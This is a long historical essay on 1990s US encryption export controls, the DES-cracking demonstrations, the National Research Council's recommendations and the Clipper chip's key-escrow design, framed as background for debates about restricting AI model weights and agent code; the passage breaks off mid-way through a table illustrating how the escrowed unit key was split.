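# Encryption export controls and the Clipper chip in the 1990s, and what they show about restricting AI code and model weights

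## Encryption and the export rules that classed it as a weapon

For most of the 1990s the United States government licensed exports of strong encryption software under the same regulations as missiles, tanks and machine guns. Encryption scrambles information so that only someone with the right key can read it. Until the 1970s its users were mostly soldiers, diplomats and spies, and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, had an interest in keeping good encryption from spreading abroad. Personal computers and the internet then gave banks, software firms and private individuals a use for it too. Companies, cryptographers and civil liberties groups fought the export rules throughout the decade, and by 2000 the government had dropped most of them. Writers on AI policy have returned to the episode because an AI model, like encryption software, is a file that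 anyone who has it can copy and send abroad.

### Keys and brute-force search

An encryption program uses a key to scramble readable text. When the scrambling method, or cipher, is public, as it often is, security depends on the key. The key is a long number stored as bits (ones and zeros), and the number of bits is the key length. Blaze, Diffie and colleagues (1996), in *Minimal Key Lengths for Symmetric Ciphers to Provide Adequate Commercial Security*, compared a good cipher to a combination lock on a safe. A burglar who cannot hear or feel the lock's workings has to try combinations until the door opens. Trying a cipher's keys in the same way is called brute-force search. Blaze and colleagues defined a cipher as strong if an attacker has no shortcut around this search and there are too many keys for the search to be practical. In the export debate, "strong" was used more crudely, usually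 for anything with a key longer than 40 bits.

In conventional, or symmetric, encryption, the same key encrypts and decrypts a message, so two people must agree on a key before they can write to each other secretly. Public-key encryption, which came out of academic research in the 1970s, removes that need. Each user has a pair of keys and publishes one of them. Anyone can encrypt a message with the published key, but only the matching private key can decrypt it. Because public-key arithmetic is slow, most software uses it only to send a new symmetric key, which then encrypts the message itself. An attacker can therefore target either step. All known public-key systems are open to mathematical shortcuts that are faster than trying every key, and Blaze and colleagues estimated that public keys must be ten or more times as long as symmetric keys to give the same protection. A 512-bit public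 key and a 40-bit symmetric key can both be weak, despite the difference in length.

For symmetric keys the arithmetic is easy, because each added bit doubles the number of keys an attacker must try. A 40-bit key is one of 2⁴⁰ possibilities, about 1.1 trillion. A 56-bit key is one of 2⁵⁶, about 72 quadrillion, so the sixteen extra bits multiply the work by 65,536. Take a computer that tests a million keys a second:

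- 40 bits: 2⁴⁰ ÷ 1,000,000 ≈ 1.1 million seconds, or about 13 days.
- 56 bits: 2⁵⁶ ÷ 1,000,000 ≈ 72 billion seconds, or about 2,300 years.

Those are the times for trying every key. On average, a search finds the right one halfway through, after about six days or about 1,140 years.

A million keys a second was a realistic speed for the period. *Export Controls* (1996), a chapter in the National Research Council's study of encryption policy, reports that in January 1996 an undergraduate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found a 40-bit key in eight days on a single $83,000 graphics computer, which tested about 830,000 keys a second. In the summer of 1995, Damien Doligez of the French research institute INRIA also took eight days, using about 120 workstations and a few parallel computers. He was attacking an order form, with a made-up name and address, sent to Netscape's online shop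 in the browser's "secure" mode.

The figure of 2,300 years assumes one ordinary computer, but an attacker can use many. Brute-force search splits evenly across machines, so twice as many finish in half the time. Specialised chips also test keys far faster than general-purpose processors. In late 1995, Blaze and colleagues estimated what such attacks would cost. A programmable chip on a card, at about $400, would recover a 40-bit key in five hours on average, or eight cents a key over the life of the chip. For a 56-bit key, $10,000 of these chips would need a year and a half, but a firm that spent $300,000 on custom chips could recover the key in about three hours.

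Fifty-six bits mattered because it was the key length of the Data Encryption Standard, or DES, probably the most widely used cipher in the world at the time. The National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996) traces DES to an IBM design with a 128-bit key, which shrank to 56 bits before the government adopted the standard in 1977. The NSA had recommended changes to the design, and outsiders suspected the agency of weakening it. Twenty years later officials were still telling Congress that keys of about this size were beyond the reach of the police. At a House hearing in June 1997 the director of the FBI, Louis Freeh, asked the deputy director of the NSA, William Crowell, how long a $3 million Cray supercomputer would need for one message. Crowell's answer was 7,000 years for a 64-bit key. (A 56-bit key has 256 times fewer possibilities, so on that reckoning the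 Cray would have needed about 27 years for DES.)

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil liberties group in San Francisco, set out to refute this kind of testimony by building the machine. Its DES Cracker was an ordinary personal computer controlling about 1,500 custom chips. The chips eliminated nearly all the wrong keys, and software on the computer checked the few that remained. EFF's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) About the Electronic Frontier Foundation's "DES Cracker" Machine* (1998) gives a budget of about $210,000, with $80,000 for design and testing and $130,000 for materials, and a final cost of "well under" $250,000. Volunteers wrote the control software in four to five weeks. On 13 July 1998 the team started the machine on a public challenge set by the company RSA Laboratories. It tested an average of 88 billion keys a second and found the right one in 56 hours.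 EFF noted that the previous record was 39 days, set by a network of tens of thousands of computers.

The 56-hour result involved some luck, because the key lay in the first quarter of the keys that the machine searched. The machine was designed to take four and a half days on average, much longer than the three hours that Blaze and colleagues had estimated for hardware at a similar price. Their cost estimates for custom hardware were therefore optimistic, but much more accurate than the testimony. The table compares the two speeds and adds the 128-bit keys that careful users were choosing by then.

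| Key length | Possible keys | All keys at 1 million a second | All keys at 88 billion a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 13 days | 12 seconds |
| 56 bits | 72 quadrillion | 2,300 years | 9 days |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | about 10²⁵ years | about 10²⁰ years |

The DES Cracker's chips could test only DES keys, though EFF expected the same design techniques to work against other ciphers with short keys. Encrypting with a 128-bit key typically takes little more computing than encrypting with a 40-bit key, as Blaze and colleagues pointed out, so vendors sold the weaker kind because of the law, not for engineering reasons.

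### Two laws and two lists

The Arms Export Control Act of 1976 lets the President control the export and import of "defense articles". Presidents have delegated that power to the Secretary of State, whose department exercises it through the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, or ITAR. The Munitions List, part of ITAR, sets out these articles. The State Department decides what goes on the list, with the agreement of the Department of Defense, and anyone who wants to export a listed article must first get a licence from the State Department's Office of Defense Trade Controls.

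The version of these rules that applied for much of the decade appeared in the Federal Register (1993), the government's official gazette, on 22 July 1993. It listed firearms in Category I, howitzers and flamethrowers in Category II, and rockets and torpedoes in Category IV. Encryption was in Category XIII, "Auxiliary Military Equipment", between military cameras and diving gear. The entry covered cryptographic equipment and software "with the capability of maintaining secrecy or confidentiality of information", whether the buyer's purpose was military or civilian. A program for encrypting a doctor's patient records therefore fell under the same entry as an army's cipher machine.

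The same regulations set a narrower test for articles that the State Department might add to the list later, which had to be specifically designed or adapted for a military application. Most commercial encryption would probably have failed that test, but the test did not apply because encryption software was already on the list.

The rules restricted movement across the border. It was an offence to export a listed article without a licence, to attempt or conspire to do so, or to break the terms of a licence, and a wilful violation could bring a fine or prison. Temporary imports of defence articles had their own licensing rules, but in practice encryption products came into the country freely. Exports for use in Canada generally needed no licence. Inside the United States, anyone could write, sell, buy and use encryption of any strength. The one large qualification was that "export" included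 disclosing controlled technical data to a foreign person, even on American soil.

A second and milder regime ran alongside this one. Under the Export Administration Act the Department of Commerce controlled "dual-use" goods, those with both civilian and military applications. Its rules are the Export Administration Regulations, or EAR, and its list is the Commerce Control List. (The Act lapsed in 1994, and the President kept the regulations alive by executive order.) Some encryption products were on this list and most were on the other, and a vendor cared a great deal which. The National Research Council compared the two as they stood in 1996:

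| | Munitions List (State Department) | Commerce Control List (Commerce Department) |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for a decision | None | 120 days |
| Approval before export | Required | Generally not required |
| Grounds for refusing a licence | Very general, such as the national interest | Specific, such as a high likelihood of diversion to a proscribed country |
| Judicial review of licensing decisions | None | By a federal judge or an administrative law judge |
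| Foreign availability | Considered if the State Department chose | Considered by law |
| Periodic review of listed items | Not required | Required |

Foreign availability means whether a customer can get an equivalent product from outside the country restricting its export. This was the most contentious issue for software. An American company that lost a sale to a foreign rival with a comparable product could report this to the Commerce Department, which had to consider it. The State Department did not have to consider such evidence or answer by a deadline, and the company could not challenge a refusal in court.

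The National Research Council thought the most important difference between the two lists was how often a vendor needed approval. The government reviewed a product on the Commerce list once, and the vendor could then market it abroad like any other program. Until September 1994, almost every encryption export under the Munitions List needed its own licence unless the vendor had an approved foreign distributor. Licensing each export was tolerable for a company selling a few cipher machines to a foreign ministry, but ill-suited to one selling word processors by the hundred thousand.

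### Asking which list applied

A firm unsure whether its product was controlled as a munition could ask the State Department's Office of Defense Trade Controls for a "commodity jurisdiction" ruling. Under the 1993 regulations, it had to submit a history of the product's design, development and use, with brochures and specifications, in seven collated sets. The State Department then consulted the Defense and Commerce departments when it thought this appropriate, and had to send the firm a preliminary response within ten working days. If there was no final ruling after 45 days, the firm could only write and ask for faster handling. A firm that disagreed with the ruling could appeal only within the State Department, first to the director of its Center for Defense Trade, who had 30 days to reply, and then to an Assistant Secretary of State.

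On 9 March 1994 Phil Karn, an engineer in San Diego, asked the State Department to rule on a disk of source code from *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook by Bruce Schneier. The department referred the request to Commerce, Defense and the NSA. Its reply of 11 May, *Request for Commodity Jurisdiction Determination* (1994), classed the disk as a defense article under Category XIII. The disk included DES and other modern ciphers, but also the sixteenth-century Vigenère cipher and Enigma, which German forces used in the Second World War. The department ruled this way because each listing was in its own file, ready for a programmer to compile into a working routine. Karn appealed, and the department upheld the ruling because someone could use the software to keep information secret.

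Karn's request was harder to get approved because the disk held source code. Source code is a program as people write and read it, while object code is the same program translated for a machine to run. Object code is difficult to alter, but someone with the source code can lengthen the key, or take the encryption out and put it into another program. The National Research Council found that when the State Department moved a product to the Commerce list, it usually moved only the object code and kept the source code on the Munitions List.

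### The 40-bit exemption

Before 1983 every encryption export needed an individual licence from the State Department. Officials then loosened the rules in small steps. In 1990 they gave the Commerce Department control of products that only check a user's identity or detect tampering, and so keep nothing secret. They also began to consider mass-market software case by case. In 1992 the Software Publishers Association, a trade body, agreed with the NSA that the State Department would move certain mass-market programs to the Commerce list more or less automatically. This agreement shaped the software people actually used, and the resulting products became known as export-grade.

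The conditions were narrow:

- The program had to encrypt with RC2 or RC4, two ciphers belonging to the company RSA Data Security, and the key had to be 40 bits long.
- If a program contained both ciphers, it could not run the same data through both. Otherwise a vendor might have stacked them to get more strength than either gave alone.
- The method for exchanging keys also had a ceiling: 512 bits if it was a public-key method, 64 bits if it was symmetric.
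- Neither the user nor any other program could be able to change the encryption, the handling of keys, or the length of either kind of key.

The vendor then had to pass what the State Department called a vector test. The department sent the vendor test data and a random key, and the vendor encrypted the data with its product and sent back the result. If the result matched the known correct answer, the product qualified. The test confirmed that the product implemented the approved cipher properly.

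The other limits depended on the last condition on the list, because without it a customer abroad could have bought the weak version and swapped in a strong cipher. The State Department and the NSA also claimed control over programs that contained no encryption, if the maker had left an interface through which a user could add it. The text of ITAR did not mention such programs. The State Department published the detailed conditions for the exemption in October 1992 in one of its own newsletters, *Defense Trade News*, rather than in the Federal Register, and could change them without inviting public comment.

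The National Research Council's committee looked for an analytical basis for the 40-bit limit, found none, and concluded that the number was most likely a political compromise. Engineers saw immediately that 40 bits would protect little. *NSA allows encryption*, Garfinkel's news report on the agreement, quoted Avadis Tevanian, director of system software at the computer maker NeXT, who thought that a few hundred of his company's workstations could break such a message in a day. Eugene Spafford, a security expert at Purdue University, inferred, as many outsiders did, that the NSA either wanted encryption to be difficult and expensive to use or knew how to break the kind it was allowing out. The suspicion was reasonable, but the National Research Council pointed out that if permission to export proves a cipher is weak, no key length the government could agree to would satisfy its critics.

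DES, at 56 bits, still could not be exported in mass-market products, but some customers could get it. Products built solely for banking or money transactions were exempt from the Munitions List whatever their strength, because the security agencies accepted that the world's financial system needed good protection, and because banks were the main buyers of encryption when the exemption was written. Banks, brokers and insurers could also usually get licences for strong encryption in their internal communications, as could the foreign offices and subsidiaries of American firms. These licences were granted under informal practice rather than published rules, and a vendor often could not find out in advance whether a particular foreign customer counted as American-controlled.

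The 40-bit limit mostly affected ordinary customers abroad, who relied on whatever protection their software had switched on. Determined users could avoid the limit from the start by finding, building or copying a better tool.

### Dates from 1991 to 2000

- **1991.** The American programmer Phil Zimmermann releases PGP, a free program for strong encryption, and copies spread over the internet.
- **1992.** The Software Publishers Association and the NSA agree on the 40-bit exemption.
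- **April 1993.** The White House announces the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls while letting the police obtain the keys under legal authority. It becomes a voluntary federal standard in February 1994.
- **July 1993.** The State Department issues its revised ITAR, with encryption still on the Munitions List.
- **Summer 1995.** Doligez breaks a 40-bit message from Netscape's browser.
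- **December 1996.** The State Department cuts its entry in the Federal Register (1996) down to military encryption. The Commerce Department takes over the rest, still with a licence requirement for many products.
- **July 1998.** EFF's DES Cracker finds a 56-bit key in 56 hours. In January 1999, working with nearly 100,000 computers on the internet, it helps to find another in 22 hours and 15 minutes, as EFF's *Cracking DES* records.
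- **January 2000.** The Commerce Department lifts most of the remaining controls on commercial encryption and on published source code.

An AI model's weights are the numbers, learned in training, that make it work. An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download and run. Agent code is the ordinary software that lets a model take actions in sequence, such as running commands or browsing the web.

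## The arguments for control, against it and for a middle course

Most people in the dispute saw both benefits and dangers in encryption. The FBI accepted that honest users needed protection their adversaries could not defeat, and Phil Zimmermann, the author of PGP, told the Senate that cryptography could help criminals hide. The two sides disagreed about what the government should do when the same software serves both honest users and criminals. Intelligence and police agencies wanted to slow the spread of encryption or keep a means of decrypting what it protected. Cryptographers, civil libertarians and software firms opposed them, for different reasons. Congress asked the National Research Council for a study, and in 1996 the Council's committee proposed a compromise.

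### The agencies: delay abroad, access at home

The officials behind the export controls did not expect them to work for ever, so their case for control was that it would buy time. *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a National Research Council report, drew on conversations with senior officials and concluded that the controls had two purposes. One was to delay the spread and use of strong encryption around the world. The other was to watch and influence what firms were building, since a company that wanted an export licence had to show the government how its product worked. Senior intelligence officials accepted that signals intelligence, the interception of other people's communications, would yield less in the long run.

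Export controls were most valuable for delaying the use of encryption by ordinary people. The National Research Council explained that much general intelligence comes from monitoring large volumes of unencrypted traffic and selecting the items of interest. If most people encrypted their messages, even with the weak keys that firms could already export, selection would become far harder, because an agency able to break any single message might still not know which ones to break.

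Stewart Baker, the NSA's general counsel from 1992 to 1994, described a similar priority in a 2021 interview with Jarvis and Martin, in *A Milestone in Encryption Control*. Baker said the agency knew that criminals, terrorists and Zimmermann could all write their own encryption, but was not very worried because it expected small companies to make mistakes that it could exploit. He said the NSA would have accepted a deal guaranteeing that no company earning more than $10 million a year would ever try to write an encryption program. On this account, a free program circulating among enthusiasts did not defeat the policy, but a large vendor putting sound encryption into everybody's software would have done so.

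Security officials preferred the Munitions List because it gave them secrecy as well as wide discretion. The National Research Council noted that the arms export law let them classify their reasons for a decision and so protect sensitive information about the case.

Export rules did not address police concerns about encryption used inside the United States. The FBI warned in a report that unregulated use of excellent cryptography would create "an electronic sanctuary for conducting criminal activities, unfettered by legal process". Jarvis and Martin date the report to 1992, but the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), which obtained it under the Freedom of Information Act, describes it as undated. In a passage quoted by McCullagh (1997), the FBI asked for "a national policy embodied in legislation" to cover domestic use. The policy would give legitimate users strong protection, guarantee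 the police real-time decryption, and prohibit any cryptography that could not meet that standard.

The FBI, the NSA and the Justice Department set out their reasoning in *Encryption* (1993), an FBI briefing for the National Security Council. About 19 million people had sent nearly 15 billion e-mails in 1992, and e-mail was replacing live conversation, so it would increasingly become a target of surveillance. Mass-market publishers could include encryption in their software at essentially no cost, so the agencies expected it to become common in every kind of communication. Investigators needed to understand calls, faxes and e-mails in real time, although they could wait to read a large file transfer. Technical solutions would work only if manufacturers built them into all encryption products, and the agencies concluded that Congress would have to make this compulsory. Their reasoning is sound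 as far as it goes, because a suspect with a choice of products has good reason to avoid one that the police can decrypt.

The agencies feared losing the ability to wiretap. In March 1995 Louis Freeh, the FBI's director, told the House Judiciary Committee that drug cartels, terrorists and kidnappers would soon use the telephone with impunity. The Council's study, published by the National Academies Press, describes a plot that telephone wiretaps allowed the authorities to prevent. The El Rukn gang in Chicago, acting for the Libyan government, had planned to shoot down an airliner inside the United States with a stolen military weapon.

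The agencies proposed key escrow, in which third parties hold copies of encryption keys and release them under legal order. Dorothy Denning, a computer scientist at Georgetown University who advised the FBI, was a prominent academic supporter of the idea. In *Hiding Crimes in Cyberspace*, she and William Baugh argued that encryption is critical to electronic commerce and private life, but that it can also deny the police the evidence for a conviction or the intelligence to prevent an attack, or at least make an investigation slower and more expensive. If both claims are true, a system that gives everyone strong encryption and gives the courts a key looks better than weak encryption for everyone or strong encryption without court access. Escrow also offered businesses a way to recover their files if they lost their own keys. The agencies' supporters hoped that a good escrowed product would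 satisfy most of the demand for security and leave a smaller market for products without escrow.

Baker remembered Vice President Al Gore saying that every other option required "very unsatisfying compromises" and that escrow "elegantly addresses the issue". In 2021 Baker still thought the NSA had been right. Baker said that supporting privacy in the abstract was different from living with the consequences of guaranteeing it to every person on the planet.

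### Cryptographers and civil libertarians: a check on future governments

Supporters of escrow relied on the safeguard that police would need a court order to get a key. Zimmermann (1996) replied in *Zimmermann's Senate testimony* that technology infrastructures tend to last for generations, while laws and policies "can change overnight". A country that builds its telephone and computer networks for easy surveillance has to trust every government it will ever elect, including bad ones. Zimmermann warned that a government that used the network to watch everyone who opposed it might be the last one the country elected. Zimmermann proposed asking which technologies would most strengthen a police state and not letting the government deploy them.

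Zimmermann gave examples of government abuse, though the argument did not depend on the current government being wicked. The FBI had tapped Martin Luther King's telephone and spied on the civil rights and anti-war movements, and President Nixon had kept a list of enemies. A 1994 law required telephone companies to build remote wiretapping into their switches. The FBI then asked for enough capacity to tap one per cent of all calls in major cities at once, at a time when American courts ordered about a thousand wiretaps a year. By Zimmermann's account, Congress turned down the request in 1995.

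Computers had also made surveillance cheaper. Officials had to intercept and steam open each paper letter, which Zimmermann compared to fishing with a hook and line. He compared scanning e-mail for keywords to driftnet fishing. The expense of opening mail had protected ordinary people's privacy, and he thought only encryption strong enough to keep out major governments could replace that protection. The agencies could be right that encryption took away a power they had always had, and Zimmermann could still be right that it prevented them from acquiring a much larger one.

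People living under other governments had even more at stake. Zimmermann told the senators that Amnesty International used PGP and that the program protected witnesses to human rights abuses in Burma, Guatemala, Tibet and the Balkans. If export controls had worked, they would have kept the program from these people.

Other campaigners argued against controls in less apocalyptic terms. At the same hearing, Rotenberg (1996), in *Testimony of Marc Rotenberg*, called strong encryption the cornerstone of personal privacy and online security. Berman (1996), in *How Current U.S. Encryption Policy Fails to Meet the Needs*, argued that the internet was unlike the telephone system and that user-controlled tools were better than centralised solutions on a global network. Godwin (1994), a lawyer at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, told readers of *A Chip Over My Shoulder*, a magazine column against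 Clipper, that their government was "deeply troubled by the possibility that you can keep a secret". He thought it unclear whether officials were right to fear that wiretaps would become less useful.

Researchers also objected that, because the export rules covered source code, a scientist who published a program could be exporting a weapon. Daniel Bernstein, who sued the State Department in 1995, thought the rules silly as well as unlawful. The rules allowed the export of hash functions, which detect changes in data without hiding it, and he had written a short program, Snuffle, that used a hash function to encrypt data. His lawyer, Cindy Cohn, asked the courts to hold that the First Amendment protects "science on the internet, just as it does ... science on paper". Peter Junger, a law professor, objected to needing a licence to teach a class that included foreign students.

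The argument for openness was partly practical. Cryptographers test a cipher by publishing it and letting others attack it. Rules that discourage publication therefore threaten the quality of everyone's encryption, including the government's.

Critics distrusted escrow not only because an official might misuse a key, but also because it deliberately adds a second way into every message and relies on people following procedures to keep it safe. In a 1997 report quoted by Jarvis and Martin, a group of cryptographers that included Matt Blaze and Whitfield Diffie concluded that a secure system on the scale the government wanted was "far beyond the experience and current competency of the field". Critics also feared that a voluntary scheme would establish the systems needed for a compulsory one.

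The critics were right that the agencies thought escrow would have to be mandatory. The Clinton administration said publicly that a ban on domestic encryption would be inappropriate, and none became law. But in a 1993 briefing, two months before the announcement of Clipper, the FBI, the NSA and the Justice Department had told the White House that such schemes could work only if they were mandatory. EPIC published the briefing, which came from the FBI's papers, in August 1995.

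### Software firms: customers and foreign rivals

*Doomed to Repeat History* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015), a history sympathetic to the campaign for encryption, describes a coalition of industry groups, privacy advocates and technologists from across the political spectrum. The members wanted many of the same changes but did not share a philosophy. A software firm, for example, could oppose the controls because it wanted to sell its product, even if it had no view on police states.

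The commercial argument against export controls was that they cost firms sales. Encryption may not be the most important feature to a bank or manufacturer choosing software, but it has to be there. The President's Export Council Subcommittee on Encryption, which advised the government, wrote in 1998 that "it is a checklist item, and its absence is a deal breaker". An export rule aimed at encryption could therefore cost a firm the sale of an entire database or e-mail system. Licensing delays made this worse. The National Research Council found that a firm could negotiate a large sale in days or weeks, while a licensing decision sometimes took many months or even years.

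Opponents of the controls also pointed to foreign competition. In June 1993 the Software Publishers Association, which represented more than a thousand companies, counted 143 foreign encryption products on the world market and 133 American ones. At least 48 of the foreign products used DES, which American firms could not include in mass-market exports. Douglas Miller, who handled government affairs for the association, recalled its message as "the genie is out of the bottle". It argued that if buyers could get strong encryption elsewhere, the controls put American firms at a disadvantage and did nothing for national security. That conclusion depends on whether the foreign products were real substitutes, which a count of products cannot establish by itself.

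Firms also argued to security officials that somebody was going to supply the world with encryption, and that the NSA would be better off if the suppliers were American companies whose products it could study. William Reinsch, who ran export administration at the Commerce Department under Clinton, came to share this view. He said it was better for foreigners to buy an American product than an Israeli, Russian or French one "that we didn't know anything about". By this argument, the agencies' first purpose conflicted with their second, because too much delay would keep the government from knowing what people were using.

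In 1994 Representative Maria Cantwell introduced a bill, which never passed, to move all mass-market encryption software to the Commerce Department's list. The software industry strongly supported it. Advocates said the Commerce rules were more balanced and could still keep exports from dangerous destinations. The National Research Council sympathised but thought the bill missed the main difficulty, because moving a product to the Commerce list would not automatically free it for export, and security officials could still influence its licensing.

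The firms objected to escrow, saying that foreign customers would not trust a product if the American government could get its keys. Baker thought that nobody had examined this claim closely. He suggested that a vendor could have left the keys to products sold in Turkey with a Turkish escrow agent, subject to Turkish courts. This would have answered a Turkish government's objection to American access, but not Zimmermann's worry about citizens' own governments.

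The firms were also less hostile to police access than their allies were, and many objected to terms that would lose them customers rather than to access itself. In the Congressional Record's *Administration's Digital Telephony Proposal* (1992), a senator reported that IBM, Microsoft, AT&T and others were concerned about the FBI's plans for telephone networks, but agreed that the bureau was entitled to "full cooperation" in using its wiretap powers. Jim Bidzos, the head of RSA Data Security, wrote in 1997 that one key-recovery plan was like handing the government "the keys to all of our personal and professional lives", but in 2021 he recalled that he had never rejected government access on principle.

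### The National Research Council: relax in steps

The Council's committee had 16 members, and 13 of them had security clearances that let them hear the government's secret evidence. Those 13 concluded that the classified details mattered in particular cases but were not essential to the general argument. This conclusion removed a defence officials had often relied on, that outsiders would agree with them if they knew what the agencies knew.

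The committee predicted that widespread private use of encryption, in the United States and abroad, was inevitable in the long run, and judged that the advantages outweighed the disadvantages. Encryption protects criminals from the police, but it also protects businesses from criminals and foreign spies, and the committee thought that a debate framed as privacy against security left out this second effect. It believed that export controls could slow the spread of products but could not contain knowledge. The government therefore had limited time to influence how encryption spread, and would waste it by promoting systems that buyers did not want.

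The committee made six main recommendations:

1. Congress should pass no law against making, selling or using any kind of encryption inside the United States.
2. Congress and the executive should settle encryption policy through open public debate.
3. Policy on commercial encryption should follow the market more closely.
4. The government should relax export controls in steps, but keep some.
5. It should help the police and intelligence agencies adapt to a world with more encryption.
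6. It should find a way to promote information security in the private sector, a job that no agency then had.

The committee made its first recommendation partly because it thought a congressional ban on encryption without escrow would be hard to enforce. People could still download the software from foreign sites, or encrypt a message themselves before passing it through an approved device. Prosecutors might struggle even to prove that a file was encrypted, because compressed data can look much the same. The committee also expected serious First Amendment challenges to a ban.

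It rejected ending all export controls at once because it accepted the agencies' account of what they would lose. Most American software sold abroad might soon have included encryption that the government would have had trouble influencing or even monitoring. Foreign governments might also have responded with import controls. Gradual relaxation would give the agencies time to adjust and let the government measure the effect of each step before taking the next.

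#### The 56-bit proposal

The first step was to let firms export products with 56-bit DES as easily as they could export those with 40-bit keys. Cryptographers had studied DES in public for 20 years without finding a practical shortcut for breaking it, vendors paid no fee to use it, and customers around the world knew its name. The committee thought foreign buyers who rejected 40-bit encryption would probably accept DES. It also thought American intelligence would be better off if they did, since foreign vendors might otherwise sell them something stronger.

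Under the proposal, a product could not let the user apply DES repeatedly for extra strength. The vendor also had to give the government full technical specifications, including source code if necessary, under a confidentiality agreement. This disclosure would not weaken a well-designed cipher. The government would raise the limit from time to time as computers improved. The committee conceded that general use of DES abroad would make it harder to decrypt significant messages, but thought the gain in everyone else's security outweighed this loss.

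The committee expected 56-bit DES to be good enough for most purposes for another decade, because only highly motivated and well-funded organisations could break it. It assumed that computing speed for a given price doubled every 18 months. A DES key is sixteen bits longer than a 40-bit key, and each extra bit doubles the work of trying every key. Ordinary workstations would therefore need sixteen doublings in speed, or 24 years, to break DES as easily as those of 1996 could break 40-bit keys.

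Attackers, however, could use specialized hardware instead of ordinary workstations. Zimmermann told the Senate in 1996 that Michael Wiener, of the Canadian firm Northern Telecom, had designed a chip that would cost $10.50 to make. A $1 million machine with 57,000 of them would find a DES key in three and a half hours on average. Zimmermann thought that allowing the export of DES now would be "a day late and a dollar short". Two years later, the EFF's DES Cracker showed that his estimate was much closer than the committee's. The proposal to raise the limit periodically was sound, but the starting point was too low.

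#### Stronger keys and access for the police

For customers who needed more than DES, the committee proposed a list of approved companies. American-controlled firms could share strong products with their foreign suppliers and customers, and large foreign firms could qualify if the government judged them trustworthy. Each company could hold its own keys, but it had to promise to use the product only for its own business and with regular partners, to keep it from anyone else, and to hand over readable text when the authorities lawfully requested it. A company that broke its promise could lose its place on the list and face legal sanctions.

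This allowed access without a central store of keys, and it suited companies with property in the United States and a reputation to protect. It offered little to dissidents or small foreign businesses, and it did not help investigators pursue people who did not want to be on a list.

The committee advised the government to experiment with escrow on its own communications and stop pressing it on everyone else. Nobody had run such a system on a large scale or knew whether customers would want one. Technology was changing too fast to impose a single design, and the people with most to hide would find ways around it. The committee also distinguished stored files from communications, which the agencies had tended to treat alike. Firms want a spare key to their stored files in case they lose the original, and the police can demand that key with a warrant or subpoena. But hardly anyone needs a spare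 key to a telephone call that has ended, so escrow for communications would serve the police almost exclusively, and users were unlikely to adopt it by choice.

The committee preferred that the network encrypt telephone calls. A mobile telephone would encrypt the call as far as the ground station, where the company would decrypt it and send it on through the ordinary system. This would keep out eavesdroppers with radio scanners but still let police with a court order listen inside the network. Callers satisfied with this protection would have less reason to buy devices that encrypted calls from end to end, so criminals would have more trouble finding such devices.

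The committee also asked Congress to consider making it a crime to use encrypted communications with intent to commit a federal crime, on the model of the mail fraud laws. It gave high priority to new technical capabilities for the police and intelligence agencies, and expected these capabilities to help the agencies more than promoting escrow to a resistant market would.

### Where the positions part

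Some of the disagreement was about values, such as how much privacy to give up for wiretaps, and no study of the 1990s can settle that. Much of the rest depends on five points that evidence or the courts could decide.

One question is whether a government can stop people from publishing code. Zimmermann and the software publishers were sure that it could not. The NSA's position, as Baker described it, could hold even if they were right, as long as large vendors still shipped products with weak encryption.

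Another question is whether a government may lawfully stop publication. Bernstein and Junger argued that licensing source code was licensing speech. The committee expected free-speech objections to a domestic ban, but it accepted continued export licensing.

The parties also disagreed about whether the controls had delayed the spread of encryption. Officials valued them for the delay, and the committee thought they had caused some, but the publishers saw no security benefit in them.

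The export controls also made American companies lose sales to foreign firms and left people who used American software with weak protection, both in the United States and abroad.

Finally, the FBI assumed that engineers could build in access for the police without also letting others in, and many cryptographers denied it. The government had by then been promoting a working example, the Clipper chip, for three years, but the committee thought that nobody yet had the experience to know how such access would work on a large scale.

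## The Clipper chip and key escrow

On 16 April 1993 the White House announced the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls while the government held a spare key to every chip. According to the National Research Council, officials preferred this approach, called key escrow, to promoting weak encryption or doing nothing. Lawyers use "escrow" for an arrangement in which a neutral party holds a deed or money until someone meets agreed conditions, and hardly anyone had applied the term to encryption before Clipper.

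### The cipher, the chip and the access field

Clipper used a cipher called Skipjack, which the NSA had designed for government communications. Its 80-bit keys were 24 bits longer than DES keys, so a brute-force search would take about 17 million times as long. A machine that tested Skipjack keys as fast as EFF's DES Cracker tested DES keys would need about 435,000 years to try them all.

The government kept Skipjack secret because, if the cipher were public, anyone could build a product that used it without the escrow. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, gave this reason in *Approval of Federal Information Processing Standards Publication 185, Escrowed Encryption Standard (EES)* (1994), the notice that made Clipper's design a federal standard. But secrecy also ruled out the open testing that cryptographers rely on, so the government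 invited several outside experts with security clearances, including Dorothy Denning, to examine Skipjack. They found no attack faster than a brute-force search, though the National Research Council noted that they had limited time and resources. In a passage that Kehl and colleagues quote, the experts predicted that it would be 36 years before breaking Skipjack by brute force cost as little as breaking DES did in 1993, which works out to one extra bit every 18 months.

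NIST wanted the cipher in hardware because users can easily alter software. The makers built the chip to resist anyone who tried to open it and copy its design. NIST estimated that this protection would hold for one to four years against a specialised laboratory spending $1 million to $4 million, a sum that a foreign intelligence service could afford.

Denning and Smid, in *Key Escrowing Today*, described the whole system in 1994. Neither was a disinterested witness, since Miles Smid managed the escrow programme at NIST and Denning had reviewed it. By their account the system used three kinds of key:

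- A session key encrypted a single call. The two telephones agreed on a new one each time, using a public-key method.
- A unit key belonged to one chip and never changed. It encrypted the session key, so that police could recover it.
- A family key was the same in every chip.

Each chip began a call by sending a 128-bit block called the Law Enforcement Access Field. The field held the 80-bit session key encrypted with the unit key, the chip's 32-bit serial number and a 16-bit checksum for detecting tampering. The chip then encrypted the whole field with the family key. Investigators who had the family key could read the serial number, but they needed the unit key to recover the session key and decrypt the call.

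### Splitting the unit key

Two government bodies, NIST and a division of the Treasury, were to hold the unit keys. Each would store one component of every key, and neither could work out a key from its own component. The method is an operation called exclusive-or, which compares two bits and gives 0 if they match and 1 if they differ. Here it is with a key of eight bits instead of 80:

| | Bits |
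|---|---|
| Unit key | 1 0 1 1 0 0 1 0 |
| First component, chosen at random | 0 1 1 0 1 1 0 0 |
| Second component: exclusive-or of the two rows above | 1 1 0 1 1 1 1 0 |

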